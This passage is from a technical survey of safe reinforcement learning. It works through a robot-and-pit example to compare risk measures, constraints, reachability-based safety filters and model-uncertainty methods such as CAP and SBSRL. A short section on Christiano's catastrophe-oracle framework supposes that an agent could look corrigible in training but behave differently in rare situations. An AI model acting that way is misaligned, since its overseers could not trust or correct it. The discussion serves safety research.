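A risk-averse agent can judge each action separately or judge the total result of a policy, and the two methods can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the company sends robots across the yard 1,000 times and replaces any that fall, with the −20 for a fall covering the cost. The chance of a fall on the short route is exactly 6.8% on each trip. A robot that judges each trip by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes scores the short route at −10.4 and the long route at 7, so it takes the long route every time. Over all 1,000 trips, the short route earns 7,960 on average and about 7,540 in the worst tenth of cases, while the long route earns 7,000. An agent that judges the total therefore takes the short route every time and should expect 68 falls.

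Repeating the trip averages out chance variation, but not uncertainty about which model is right. If models A and B are both still plausible and the robot commits to the short route throughout, the worst tenth of totals averages only about 650, because if model B is right, it is right on every trip. Applying risk aversion to whole policies then rules out the short route. But a designer who cares about the number of falls will want to limit falls directly, since a policy can achieve a good total despite many falls.

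Judging the total can also cause *time inconsistency*, where an agent makes a plan and later rejects part of it although nothing unforeseen has happened. Gagne and Dayan give an example with α = 0.1. An agent's first action pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. In B, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. At the start, the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 0.7 if the plan includes the gamble and 0 if it includes the sure 0, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it is in B, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes averages −2, so it takes the sure 0 instead.

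The agent can restore consistency by committing to its original plan. State B already makes up all of the worst tenth as seen from the start, so the agent should maximise the plain average there, which means raising α from 0.1 to 1. Another way is to *nest* the measure, applying it at every step to scores that are already risk-averse. Nesting puts heavy weight on remote dangers. When Gagne and Dayan added a string of unlikely events to state B, ending in a loss of 5 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 from B, the nested agent took a certain loss of 4 at the start to avoid it.

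They also compared the approaches in a simulated grid with a lava pit below the bottom row. The agent could leave on the right for 3 points or on the left for −2. It sometimes slipped downwards, and falling into the lava lost it 15 points. Moves to the right were twice as likely to slip. At α = 0.18, the nested agent quit immediately. An agent that applied the same α again in every state set off for the goal and turned back if it slipped. The committed agent's choices were consistent, but as a result it kept going right even in the row next to the lava, where it would have turned back if it had started there.

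No choice of α between the extremes removes the conflict. CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies monotonicity and three other axioms. Shapiro and Li cite the result that, among coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, only the mean and the worst case can be built up by applying the same kind of measure stage by stage. Chow and colleagues address this by adding the current α to the state, so that the planner keeps track of how it should change. They reported that their method finds the optimal policy for every starting α at once. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions (2025)* gives a counterexample in which starting values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all bring the agent to the same state with the same current α. Each starting value requires a different action there, so no single policy of this kind can be optimal for all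 three.

### Conservatism

The strictest conservative rule lets the robot take only actions that the data contain for its current state:

allowed(x) = { u : (x, u) is in the data }

Cohen and Hutter think copying a mentor in this way may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex one, the agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice, and an action that was safe before may no longer be safe if the environment changes. A usable rule therefore needs some notion of similarity, and the designers have to decide which differences matter.

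Conservatism can follow from pessimism. Ni and colleagues prove that restricting a learner to actions in the data is equivalent to strict pessimism with a particular plausible set. Every model in that set matches the data where data exist, but elsewhere it may give any reward, including the lowest possible reward forever. Cohen and Hutter describe a similar link, in which their pessimistic agent tends to avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before.

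Despite the equivalence, conservatism favours whatever the people who collected the data did, whether or not it was safe. If all the recorded trips used the long route, the rule picks the long route, even after engineers have measured the pit. It picks the short route if careless operators always drove past the pit, even when the chance of a fall is well measured at 6.8%.

Another version leaves the robot free to try new things as long as it does nearly as well as an existing *baseline policy*. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, worked through several ways to state this. Comparing the rewards actually received is too strict, because even the best policy can have an unlucky run. Comparing long-run averages is too loose, because they may be far from what the robot has earned so far. Comparing averages over everything the learner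 might have done is reasonable in principle, but nobody can estimate them from a single run. They settled on the expected returns of the policies that the learner actually chose. For repeated trips of fixed length, the condition after every trip k is

V(π₁) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − ε) · k · V(π_b)

Here π_b is the baseline, V is a policy's expected return for one trip, and ε is the shortfall the designers will tolerate. The algorithm proposes a promising new policy, checks the condition using a cautious estimate of the policy's value, and falls back on the baseline if the condition might fail.

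In the yard, let the long route be the baseline and ε be 0.1, so that the robot must average at least 6.3 points per trip. Each long trip earns 0.7 more than required. After eight of them the robot has 56 points and can take a short trip and still meet the requirement even if model B is right, because 56 + 1 = 57 exceeds 9 × 6.3 = 56.7. The rule thus permits a trip with a 30% chance of a fall. It protects the robot's average performance, as Garcelon and colleagues intended, and limits the hazard only through the points lost in a fall. Their main algorithm also assumes that the robot eventually gets from any state to any other under every policy, which excludes a pit with no way out.

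Conservatism can also apply to what the robot counts as acceptable. An ordinary classifier trained on approved and rejected routes may learn the simplest rule that separates them, such as "any route that stays out of the pit". A *conservative concept* is a fairly simple rule that covers the approved examples and as little else as possible, such as "paved routes, at walking speed, at least two metres from the pit". This narrower rule also excludes a route across a frozen pond, even though nobody labelled ponds as dangerous. The rule must still allow some routes that differ from the examples, or the robot could do nothing new.

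This kind of rule is useful against hazards that nobody has named, but a strong search can still find the most extreme case the rule allows, such as a paved route exactly two metres from the pit, on a slope that none of the approved routes had. The designers also have to define resemblance by the yard itself, not the robot's camera images, because a tarpaulin over the pit can look just like solid ground.

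## Writing avoidance of a hazard as a requirement

Risk aversion and pessimism change how a robot scores a route, so a large enough reward can still lead it to choose a dangerous one. Designers who want the robot to stay out of the pit regardless of the reward have to specify that separately. The options range from a penalty for falling to a requirement that the robot never fall.

### A penalty in the reward

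The weakest version subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters the hazard:

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ · ( r(x_t, u_t) − λ · c(x_t, u_t) ) ]

The indicator c is 1 for a step into the hazard and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for each such step. This formulation is appealing largely because any ordinary learning algorithm can handle it.

However, a penalty doesn't set a fixed limit on the risk, because the risk the robot accepts also depends on the other payoffs. Suppose the designers score a fall as −50 instead of −20. If p is the chance of a fall, the short route is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p. That beats the long route's 7 when p is below 5%. If roadworks reduce the long route's payoff to 2, the robot will accept up to a 13% chance of a fall, although nothing about the pit has changed. To restore the 5% threshold, the designers would have to score a fall as −150.

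Finding a good weight by trial and error is also hard. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a search that tried seven penalty weights per rule in a simulated navigation task, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. Once the rules included staying out of lava, most of the resulting policies either broke the rules or navigated poorly. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its body drop below 0.4 metres. With the right weight, a penalty worked about as well as their constrained method, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

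There is one case in which a penalty does the work of a strict rule. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, consider a world without chance, in which some policy can avoid failure for good. They prove that a finite penalty is then enough to make the best policy a safe one, and that any larger penalty works too. Leaving out a one-step correction, the penalty must exceed

(G_fail − G_safe) / γᵀ

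Here G_fail is the most the robot could earn on the way to failure, G_safe is the least that the best safe policy earns from any state where failure is still avoidable, and T is the longest the robot can delay failure once it can no longer avoid it. With γ = 0.9, dividing by γᵀ multiplies the penalty by about 8 if T is 20 steps and by about 194 if T is 50. A robot that discounts future rewards heavily therefore needs very large penalties when failure can be delayed for many steps, and Massiani and colleagues warn that such penalties can make learning harder. Their result also holds only when the designers allow no risk of failure.

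### A limit on expected harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps reward and harm apart. The designers set a budget C for expected harm, and the robot looks for the most rewarding policy within it:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ C, where J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · c(x_t, u_t) ]

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and describe a limit C on expected total cost as one of the most popular. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so existing methods are easy to adapt. A fall into the pit ends the trip, so if a fall has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost of a trip is the probability of a fall. Setting C = 0.05 then limits that probability to 5%, regardless of the reward for the long route.

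Many algorithms handle the limit by turning it back into a penalty. They maximise J(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − C), raising λ while J_c(π) exceeds C and lowering it otherwise. The designers don't have to choose the weight λ themselves, but sometimes no weight gives the right policy.

Suppose engineers have measured the chance of a fall on the short route at exactly 6.8%, and the limit is 5%. The best policy within the limit picks the short route at random on about 74% of trips (0.05 / 0.068) and earns about 7.7 on average. No fixed penalty for falling makes this policy the only best choice. If a fall scores better than about −34, the robot always takes the short route and breaks the limit. If it scores worse, the robot always takes the long route and earns only 7. At the threshold, every mixture of the two routes scores the same.

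*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. With fixed weights, it either stays in one region for good or ignores the quotas and maximises its time at the base, except at one setting where all policies score equally. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent is running, so that it changes its behaviour whenever it falls behind on a quota. This works because a patrolling agent can make up missed time later, but a robot that has fallen can't make up for it by driving carefully afterwards.

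The random mixture also keeps the risk at 5% only on average. Once the robot has picked its route, the risk is 6.8% on 74% of trips. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that each run stays within the limit.

The gap is wider for hazards that a robot can enter and leave. Suppose a strip of soft ground lies beside the pit, and the designers allow an average of one step on it per trip. A policy meets this limit whether it takes one step there on every trip or 100 steps there on one trip in a hundred.

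### A limit on the chance of ever entering the hazard

If any entry at all is the problem, the designers can limit its probability directly. For a hazard H and a trip of T steps, the requirement is

P( x_t is in H for some t ≤ T ) ≤ δ

This is a *joint chance constraint*. It distinguishes between the two policies on the soft ground, because one enters the strip on every trip and the other on 1% of trips.

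A limit on the probability of ever entering the hazard is hard to learn from because each trip produces only a single yes or no. Mestres and colleagues found that using this constraint directly tended to stall learning. They and many others instead limit the expected number of steps in the hazard. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering can't exceed that number, so keeping the number below δ is sufficient, though stricter than necessary. The policy that enters the strip on 1% of trips would meet a 1% limit on the probability, but it averages one step in the strip per trip, which is 100 times the corresponding limit on expected steps.

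A probability limit is also of little use unless designers specify the period it covers. A 1% chance of a fall per trip gives a 63% chance of at least one fall in 100 independent trips (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Keeping the chance over all 100 trips to 1% requires a limit of about 0.01% per trip. The right period may be a trip, a robot's working life or the life of a whole fleet, depending on how bad a single fall would be.

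Discounting causes a similar problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a fall into a pit 200 steps away counts for 13% of its full weight (0.99²⁰⁰). A 1% limit on the discounted probability of a fall would therefore permit a 7.5% chance of falling into that pit. Discounting can make sense for rewards, but a fall does just as much harm if it happens a few minutes later.

Mestres and colleagues kept the discount because it improved learning, and they calculated its price. They discount the permitted harm along with the actual harm, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Over a trip whose last step is number T, a nominal limit of δ guarantees a probability of at most

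δ · κ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the steps t = 0, …, T

For γ = 0.99 and T = 200, κ is about 3.2, so a nominal limit of 1% guarantees only a limit of about 3.2%. Dividing the nominal limit by κ restores the 1% guarantee, but makes the policy more cautious than necessary when the danger comes early.

### Avoidance in every case

The strictest requirement is that the robot never enter the pit. If the wheels might slip by any amount at any moment, no policy that takes the robot near the pit could meet this requirement. The designers therefore have to state which cases it covers, for example by assuming that the physics is known or that disturbances stay below a set size.

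A ban on entering the pit must also cover the states from which the robot can no longer avoid it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as a fundamental problem in safety-critical control.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis* is a method for finding those states. It starts from a margin function ℓ(x), usually the distance from state x to the hazard, with a negative sign inside the hazard. The *safety value* of a state is the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it does its best to stay away:

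V(x) = max over π of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x_t), starting from x_0 = x

A negative value means that the robot will enter the hazard whatever it does. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the *safe set*. Massiani and colleagues call it the viability kernel and note that a robot will fail within a finite time after leaving it.

The definition refers to the whole future, but it can be reduced to a single step. The smallest margin over all time is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is lower. The next action can't change the present margin, so the best action is the one that leads to the state with the highest safety value. If f(x, u) is the next state after action u, this gives

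V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

This is a Bellman equation like the one used for rewards, except that it takes a minimum instead of a sum. A long safe stretch therefore can't compensate for one entry into the hazard.

Suppose the robot is driving straight at the pit and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step before each move. It is 2 metres from the edge and moving at 3 metres per step. It brakes to 2, which takes it to the edge, and then to 1, which takes it 1 metre past. Working backwards from this last state, which has a value of −1, we get min{0, −1} = −1 at the edge and min{2, −1} = −1 at the start. The robot starts on solid ground but outside the safe set, because at that speed it needs 3 metres to stop and has only 2.

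For a world with disturbances, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robust safety value, which assumes the worst disturbance d in an allowed range. In a world that is otherwise predictable, the equation becomes

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

"Every case" then means every disturbance in that range. A guarantee that a robot can cope with any gust of wind up to 10 metres per second does not cover a gust of 12.

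### Safety filters

A *safety filter* uses the safety value to check the actions of some other policy, or of a human operator. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a version with three steps:

1. Predict the next state x′ that would follow from the proposed action.
2. If V(x′) is above a small threshold, carry out the action.
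3. Otherwise, carry out the action that leads to the highest safety value.

The task policy can then pursue its reward without any knowledge of the hazard.

The earlier *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a rule that checks the value of the present state instead. The difference hardly matters when steps are short but can matter when they are long. If the robot is 4 metres from the edge and moving at 3 metres per step, its safety value is 1, so the rule lets it keep its speed. One step later it is 1 metre from the edge, still moving at 3 metres per step, and can no longer stop in time. A check on the next state would have made it brake.

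Nakamura and colleagues applied their filter to a robot arm that could spill sweets from an open bag, a hazard that is hard to define by distance. They trained a world model on camera images and other robot data, trained a classifier to recognise failures, and learned the safety value from sequences that the world model generated. A person could then steer the arm freely while the filter corrected movements that would have led to a spill. The filter also cut safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation.

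This kind of filter can take over abruptly. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a smoother alternative that changes the proposed action as little as necessary and has a setting for how strongly it intervenes near the boundary. *Human-AI Safety* also suggests filters for AI dialogue. In its hypothetical example, an assistant changes its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user can put the wrong one in the oven.

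Computing the safety value exactly takes too long when the state has many dimensions, so these systems learn an approximation. The exact equation is unsuitable as a learning target because repeated updates need not settle on a single answer. The usual solution adds a discount factor:

V(x) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(x) + γ · min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the run continues, and notes that the discounted value approaches the exact value as γ approaches 1. For any smaller γ, the formula mixes in some of the present margin, so the discounted value is never lower than the exact value and any error overstates safety. Suppose the robot is 44 metres from the edge and moving at 10 metres per step. It needs 45 metres to stop, so its exact value is −1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about +0.6, and a filter with a threshold of zero would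 treat the state as safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a form of discounting that does not move the boundary of the safe set.

### Which model the limit applies to

Each of these requirements depends on probabilities or physics that the robot has to take from its model. If several models are plausible, the designers have to decide which of them must satisfy the limit. With a 5% limit on falls, the short route passes or fails depending on that decision:

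| Reading of the 5% limit | Result for the short route | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable model must meet it | 1% chance of a fall | Passes |
| The weighted average must meet it | 6.8% chance of a fall | Fails |
| The worst plausible model must meet it | 30% chance of a fall | Fails |
| Models with 95% of the weight must meet it | Models with 80% of the weight do | Fails |

Using the most probable model is the simplest choice and the hardest to defend, since it ignores a one-in-five chance that the risk is 30%. The weighted average correctly gives the chance of a fall on the next trip, based on the robot's current information. But with the average, the short route would meet the requirement once the weight on model B fell below about 0.14, when there could still be nearly a one-in-seven chance that every trip carries a 30% risk. Designers who care about many trips therefore have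 reason to prefer one of the stricter readings.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses the worst-case reading. Its planner rejects a sequence of actions if any network in its ensemble leads to a predicted violation. In simulated navigation tasks, this planner performed better than planners that used the same models but replaced the constraint with a large penalty.

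The last row of the table contains two probabilities: the chance of a fall on a trip, and the chance that the robot has misjudged that risk because of misleading data. A phrase such as "95% safe" could refer to either. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* separates them in its theorem, which states that, with high probability over the learning process, every policy the algorithm selects will meet the limit on expected cost.

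The safe set depends on the model too. If wet ground halves the braking, a robot moving at 3 metres per step needs 7.5 metres to stop instead of 3. At 5 metres from the edge, it can stop in time on dry ground but will certainly fall on wet ground. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) make friction an input to the safety value, along with the shape of the road edge and the size of possible disturbances. They tested the resulting filter on a full-size car near the limit of its grip. The filter avoids recomputing the safe set whenever the road changes, but someone still has to supply the right friction.

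A learned safety value can also be wrong when the model's physics is right. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) points out that the learned value can overestimate or underestimate safety, so with rare arrangements of obstacles it may give no warning and mark as safe a state from which failure is unavoidable. The usual response to errors in either the physics or the safety value is to add a safety margin, but the margin can make the requirement impossible to meet.

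### When no policy meets the requirement

If a fence blocks the long route and the robot has to cross the yard, no policy that completes the task meets a 5% limit, because the short route's average risk is 6.8%. A robot that starts outside its safe set also has no policy that meets its safety requirement. Sometimes caution about the model makes the requirement impossible to meet. Ma and colleagues add a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted harm, and they found that the penalty their theory requires can be so large that no policy meets the limit.

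When no plan satisfies the constraint, the robot still has to do something. It can stay where it is if it is parked, but not if it is already rolling towards the edge. Liu and colleagues' planner falls back on the plans with the least predicted harm. When Mestres and colleagues' algorithm can't find an update that satisfies the constraint during training, it ignores the reward and only reduces the violation.

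A safety filter also has a fallback when every action leads to a negative safety value, because it can still choose the action with the highest value. But that action only limits how far the robot goes into the hazard. If a car can no longer avoid a collision, a margin based on distance alone doesn't distinguish hitting a hedge from hitting a pedestrian.

When no policy meets the limit, a penalty has the advantage that it still ranks the options. If the penalty is discounted, though, the robot may choose a later fall over an earlier one even when the later one is no better. The designers could also raise the limit until some policy meets it, but then the demands of the task would determine how much risk is acceptable, as they do with a penalty. It is better to decide in advance who may relax the limit and what the robot should do in the meantime.

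### A requirement judged by an oracle

All of these versions assume that someone can describe the hazard as a set of states or train a classifier to recognise it. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more general framework, learning with catastrophes, in which an *oracle* decides what counts as a catastrophe, an event so bad that it must not happen even once.

The agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of its observations and actions. During training, the oracle can judge any transcript, including an invented one, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. The agent can't consult the oracle while acting, and it fails if any real episode produces a catastrophic transcript. Its performance consists of the probability of failure and the reward it earns if it doesn't fail. The aim is to do as well as the best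 policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision given observations it could reasonably be expected to handle. Driving into a clearly visible pit would count, but falling because a meteorite broke the ground under the robot would not.

With unlimited access to the oracle, the trainer can search all possible environments before each episode for one in which the agent behaves catastrophically, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until it finds no more. This process ends if the learner is competent, but the search takes exponentially long. As a practical alternative, Christiano suggested training a second system, an adversary, to find the failures. The guarantee then depends on how good the adversary is. For example, an adversary that never simulates wet ground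 won't discover that the robot can't stop on it.

One objection is that the framework assumes some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything, no such policy exists, because some environment will produce the catastrophe regardless of the agent's actions. Having the oracle judge decisions instead solves this problem, but the framework then covers only catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen.

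Another reply is that the requirement may be unnecessary, because a *corrigible* agent (roughly, one that helps people stay in control and correct its mistakes) would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice, even if it were not very capable. This is plausible for obvious hazards, since a robot that understands what a pit is and wants to help its owners doesn't need a special rule against driving into one.

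The counterargument is that an agent may look corrigible in training but behave differently in rare situations, so training against catastrophes may be needed to make it reliably corrigible. An agent that is trying to help can also have a wrong model. If a helpful robot estimates a 1% chance of falling on the short route, it will take that route even if the true chance is 30%.

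## Keeping the requirement when the model may be wrong

A robot can meet a 5% limit on falls in its model and still exceed that limit in the yard. To prevent this, it needs an estimate of how wrong the model could be and a rule for acting on that estimate. One approach adds the possible error to the predicted harm. Another requires the limit to hold in every sampled model, and a third treats unfamiliar predictions as hazards in their own right. Each approach comes with a mathematical guarantee, but none rules out a fall by a particular robot on a particular trip.

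### Adding the possible error to the predicted harm

Ma and colleagues proposed CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty) in 2021. The method starts from a bound on how much a wrong model can underestimate harm.

Suppose the robot's model predicts that a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of leaving it on a crumbling edge and otherwise leaves it on firm ground, but the real chance of the edge is 20%. The robot falls half the time on the edge and never on firm ground. The model therefore predicts a 5% chance of a fall when the real chance is 10%. The error, 0.05, is the misplaced probability, 0.1, times the difference in the chance of falling between the two places, 0.5.

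Over a whole trip, such errors add up. Ma and colleagues prove that

J_c(π) ≤ Ĵ_c(π) + γβ · E_model[ Σ γᵗ · d(x_t, u_t) ]

Here J_c is the real expected harm and Ĵ_c is the harm the model predicts. The error d(x, u) is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and β is the most harm that can still follow from any state. If a fall counts as 1 unit of harm and ends the trip, β is 1. The average on the right is over trips simulated in the model. This makes the bound usable, because the robot can simulate trips but can't compute where it will really go.

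The robot doesn't know d either, but an upper bound b(x, u) on it will do. The designers add this bound to the cost of every step and require

E_model[ Σ γᵗ · ( c(x_t, u_t) + γβ · b(x_t, u_t) ) ] ≤ C

Any policy that meets this stricter limit in the model meets the original limit in the real world.

When there are finitely many states and actions, the robot can get b by counting. Let |S| be the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and n the number of times the robot has tried action u in state x. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every state and action at once:

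b(x, u) = √( |S| / (8n) · ln( 4|S||A| / δ ) )

Now divide the yard into 100 cells, with four possible moves from each. Suppose the robot has tried every move in every cell 1,000 times, and the designers accept a 5% chance that the bound fails. Then

b = √( 100/8,000 × ln 32,000 ) ≈ 0.36

With β = 1 and no discounting, the penalty adds 36 percentage points per step to the predicted chance of a fall, so even the long route exceeds the 5% limit. Reducing the penalty for a single step to 5 points would take about 52,000 tries of each move in each cell. Keeping a 20-step trip within the limit would take about 21 million, even if the model predicted no danger along the way. The penalty is larger when harm can recur at every step. With γ = 0.99, β can then be as high as 100, which makes the penalty about 36 per step, although the most harm a real step can do is 1.

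The bound is this loose partly because it allows for errors about all 100 possible next cells. If the designers know that a move can end in only five cells, they can replace the 100 in the first factor with 5. This lowers the penalty to about 0.08, but one step still exceeds the whole 5% limit.

By contrast, extending the guarantee from one policy to every policy the robot tries while learning increases the penalty only slightly. K rounds of learning add a factor of K inside the formula's logarithm, so thirty rounds raise the penalty in the yard from 0.36 to about 0.41.

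CAP's theorem therefore applies to expected harm in a world small enough for counting, and it allows a chance δ that the data were misleading. It does not limit the harm on a single trip or guarantee that any policy meets the inflated limit, and it takes the definition of harm as given.

### Tuning the penalty from observed harm

Because the theoretical penalty is usually too large to be practical, Ma and colleagues replace it with κ/√n and let a controller adjust the weight κ after each round:

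κ ← max( 0, κ + α · (J_c − C) )

Here J_c is the harm observed in the real environment and α sets the size of the adjustment. Caution increases if the last policy caused more harm than the limit allows and decreases if it caused less. To pick a starting value, the algorithm tries a large κ and halves it until some policy meets the inflated limit.

The test used 100 randomly generated gridworlds of 64 cells, where a fifth of moves slipped in a random direction. Each run had 30 rounds, with 500 new records per round and a cost limit of 0.1. "Policies over the limit" in the table is the average number per run.

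| Weight on the penalty | Average return | Average cost at the end | Policies over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by the controller | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| No penalty | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

The controller performed about as well as using no penalty, but without the violations. The last row also shows that an average is not enough to check for violations, because the average cost without a penalty ended below the limit even though about a third of the policies exceeded it.

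The zero in the top row supports the theorems less than Ma and colleagues claim. By the end of a run, the agent had on average about 59 records for each combination of cell and move. With δ at 5%, the theoretical bound for 59 records is about 1.3, which is uninformative because d can never exceed 1. The agent avoided violations because of the controller, which apparently received each policy's exact expected cost. A robot in a real yard would see only whether it fell. Ma and colleagues also mention in the appendix that the first policy earned more on average than the best policy within the limit, and suggest that the first policy may have broken the limit, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero.

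The larger tests used neural networks and estimated the harm from a single episode. In one, a simulated running robot had to keep its average speed below half that of an unrestricted runner. The tuned version broke the limit in 1.7 of 100 training episodes, compared with 80 without a penalty. A fixed weight of 1 prevented all violations but reduced reward by 25% relative to the tuned version. In the other test, a simulated racing car was never supposed to skid. The tuned version skidded in about 93 of 200 episodes, compared with 184 without a penalty. With a limit of zero, the controller's rule can only raise κ, because harm can't fall below zero.

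On the running task, the penalty was based on the largest amount of random noise that any network in the ensemble predicted, as in MOPO, and not on the model's ignorance. The racing version did account for ignorance, using disagreement between the networks.

Tuning κ from observed harm is reasonable for speeding or skidding but works badly for a pit, because the controller has to fall in to learn how cautious to be. With a 5% limit, each safe trip lowers κ by 0.05α and each fall raises it by 0.95α, so 19 safe trips undo the increase from one fall. Unless κ reaches zero first, the controller keeps getting less cautious until about one trip in twenty ends in the pit, which meets the limit on average.

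### Applying the limit to every sampled model

Designers can sample several complete models that fit the available information and allow only policies that meet the limit in all of them, instead of computing a penalty for error. Liu and colleagues' planner does this with the networks in an ensemble. The method works only if at least one of the sampled models predicts the danger.

Suppose each draw in the yard example has a 20% chance of producing model B. Five draws will miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and 30 draws will miss it about once in 800. If each draw had only a 2% chance of producing model B, even 30 draws would miss it more than half the time. When model B is among the draws, the short route fails the 5% limit because model B gives it a 30% chance of a fall.

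Yarden As, Andreas Krause and others developed this line of work in two earlier algorithms, LAMBDA (2022) and ActSafe (2024). Both aim to satisfy the limit in the worst plausible model, but they rely on approximations because finding that model exactly is usually too hard. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that As and Krause also worked on, argues that the original proofs no longer apply once an algorithm approximates the worst case. It introduces SBSRL, an algorithm with a proof about the sampled models themselves.

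SBSRL represents the physics with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. Given some data, it provides a best guess and a standard deviation for the result of every action, and the standard deviation grows with distance from the data. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw M possible versions of the physics before learning starts.
2. After each round, clip each version so that it stays within the range that the data still allow.
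3. Find the policy with the highest reward under the best guess, among those that meet the limit, less a safety margin, in all M versions.
4. Require the policy also to visit states and actions where the model is uncertain enough for the robot to learn something.
5. Run the policy, add the data and repeat. When no policy meets both requirements, drop the one about learning and return the best remaining policy.

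The proof needs only one of the M versions to be close to the real physics. A policy that meets the limit in every version also meets it in that one, even though nobody knows which one it is. The safety margin covers the remaining difference.

This differs from *scenario optimisation*, an older technique that also checks a plan against random samples. Scenario optimisation guarantees that the plan will work for most further samples from the same distribution, but a robot has only one yard, which may not resemble a typical sample. SBSRL's proof instead treats the real physics as fixed.

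### How many models the proof needs

For one version to come within a distance ζ of the real physics everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), where p = exp( −k · (B²/2 + φ(ζ)) )

The number p is a lower limit on the chance that a single draw is close enough. It depends on the number k of state coordinates, a limit B on how far the real physics may differ from the initial guess, and a quantity φ(ζ) that grows as the required match becomes closer.

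For example, with B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 440 draws for one coordinate and about 1.5 billion for four. The paper notes that the bound can be large and reports that far fewer draws work in practice; its Gaussian-process experiments used 30.

The safety margin also becomes demanding on long trips:

Δ = ζ · √k · T² · c_max / σ

T is the number of steps, c_max is the highest cost of a step, and σ is the standard deviation of the random noise. For example, a trip of 100 steps that each cost at most 1 can have a total cost of up to 100. With one coordinate and noise of 10 centimetres, keeping the margin down to 1 requires one of the sampled models to match the real physics everywhere to within a hundredth of a millimetre. Designers can sample fewer models if they accept a larger margin, but if the margin is too large, no policy will meet the limit.

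The proof also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the designers know B in advance. Most importantly, it assumes that some policy is already safe, by a margin, in every version of the physics that the initial knowledge permits. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot that starts without such a policy. In the yard, the long route would be one.

Under these assumptions, the probability is at least 1 − 2δ that every policy the algorithm runs during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. A second theorem, which needs a few more assumptions, shows that the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the robot could reach through a continuous series of safe changes from its starting policies. The algorithm may miss a better policy if every path to it passes through policies that break the limit.

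In the yard, for example, the limit bars the short route as long as a version like model B remains in the sample, and trips along the long route provide no information about the pit. With only these two routes available, the robot takes the long one, finds that no permitted trip would teach it anything useful, and stops. It meets the limit but never learns whether it needed to avoid the short route.

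### What happened in simulation and on a real car

In two simulated balancing tasks, with five runs each, SBSRL stayed within its cost limits in every round and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the model's best estimate exceeded it in both tasks. The two versions otherwise worked the same way, so the comparison supports checking the limit against several models.

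On one of the tasks, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five rounds only exploring. SBSRL optimizes for reward from the start and explores deliberately only when the most rewarding safe policy would provide too little information.

The main experiments, however, drew a fresh random prediction for each step instead of keeping the same 30 versions of the physics throughout, as the proof does. A separate comparison tested the method from the proof, which also produced no violations. A third variant drew new versions after every round and slightly exceeded the limit in one of the two tasks. The planner also enforced the limits through large fixed penalties, so even the version closest to the theory only approximated it.

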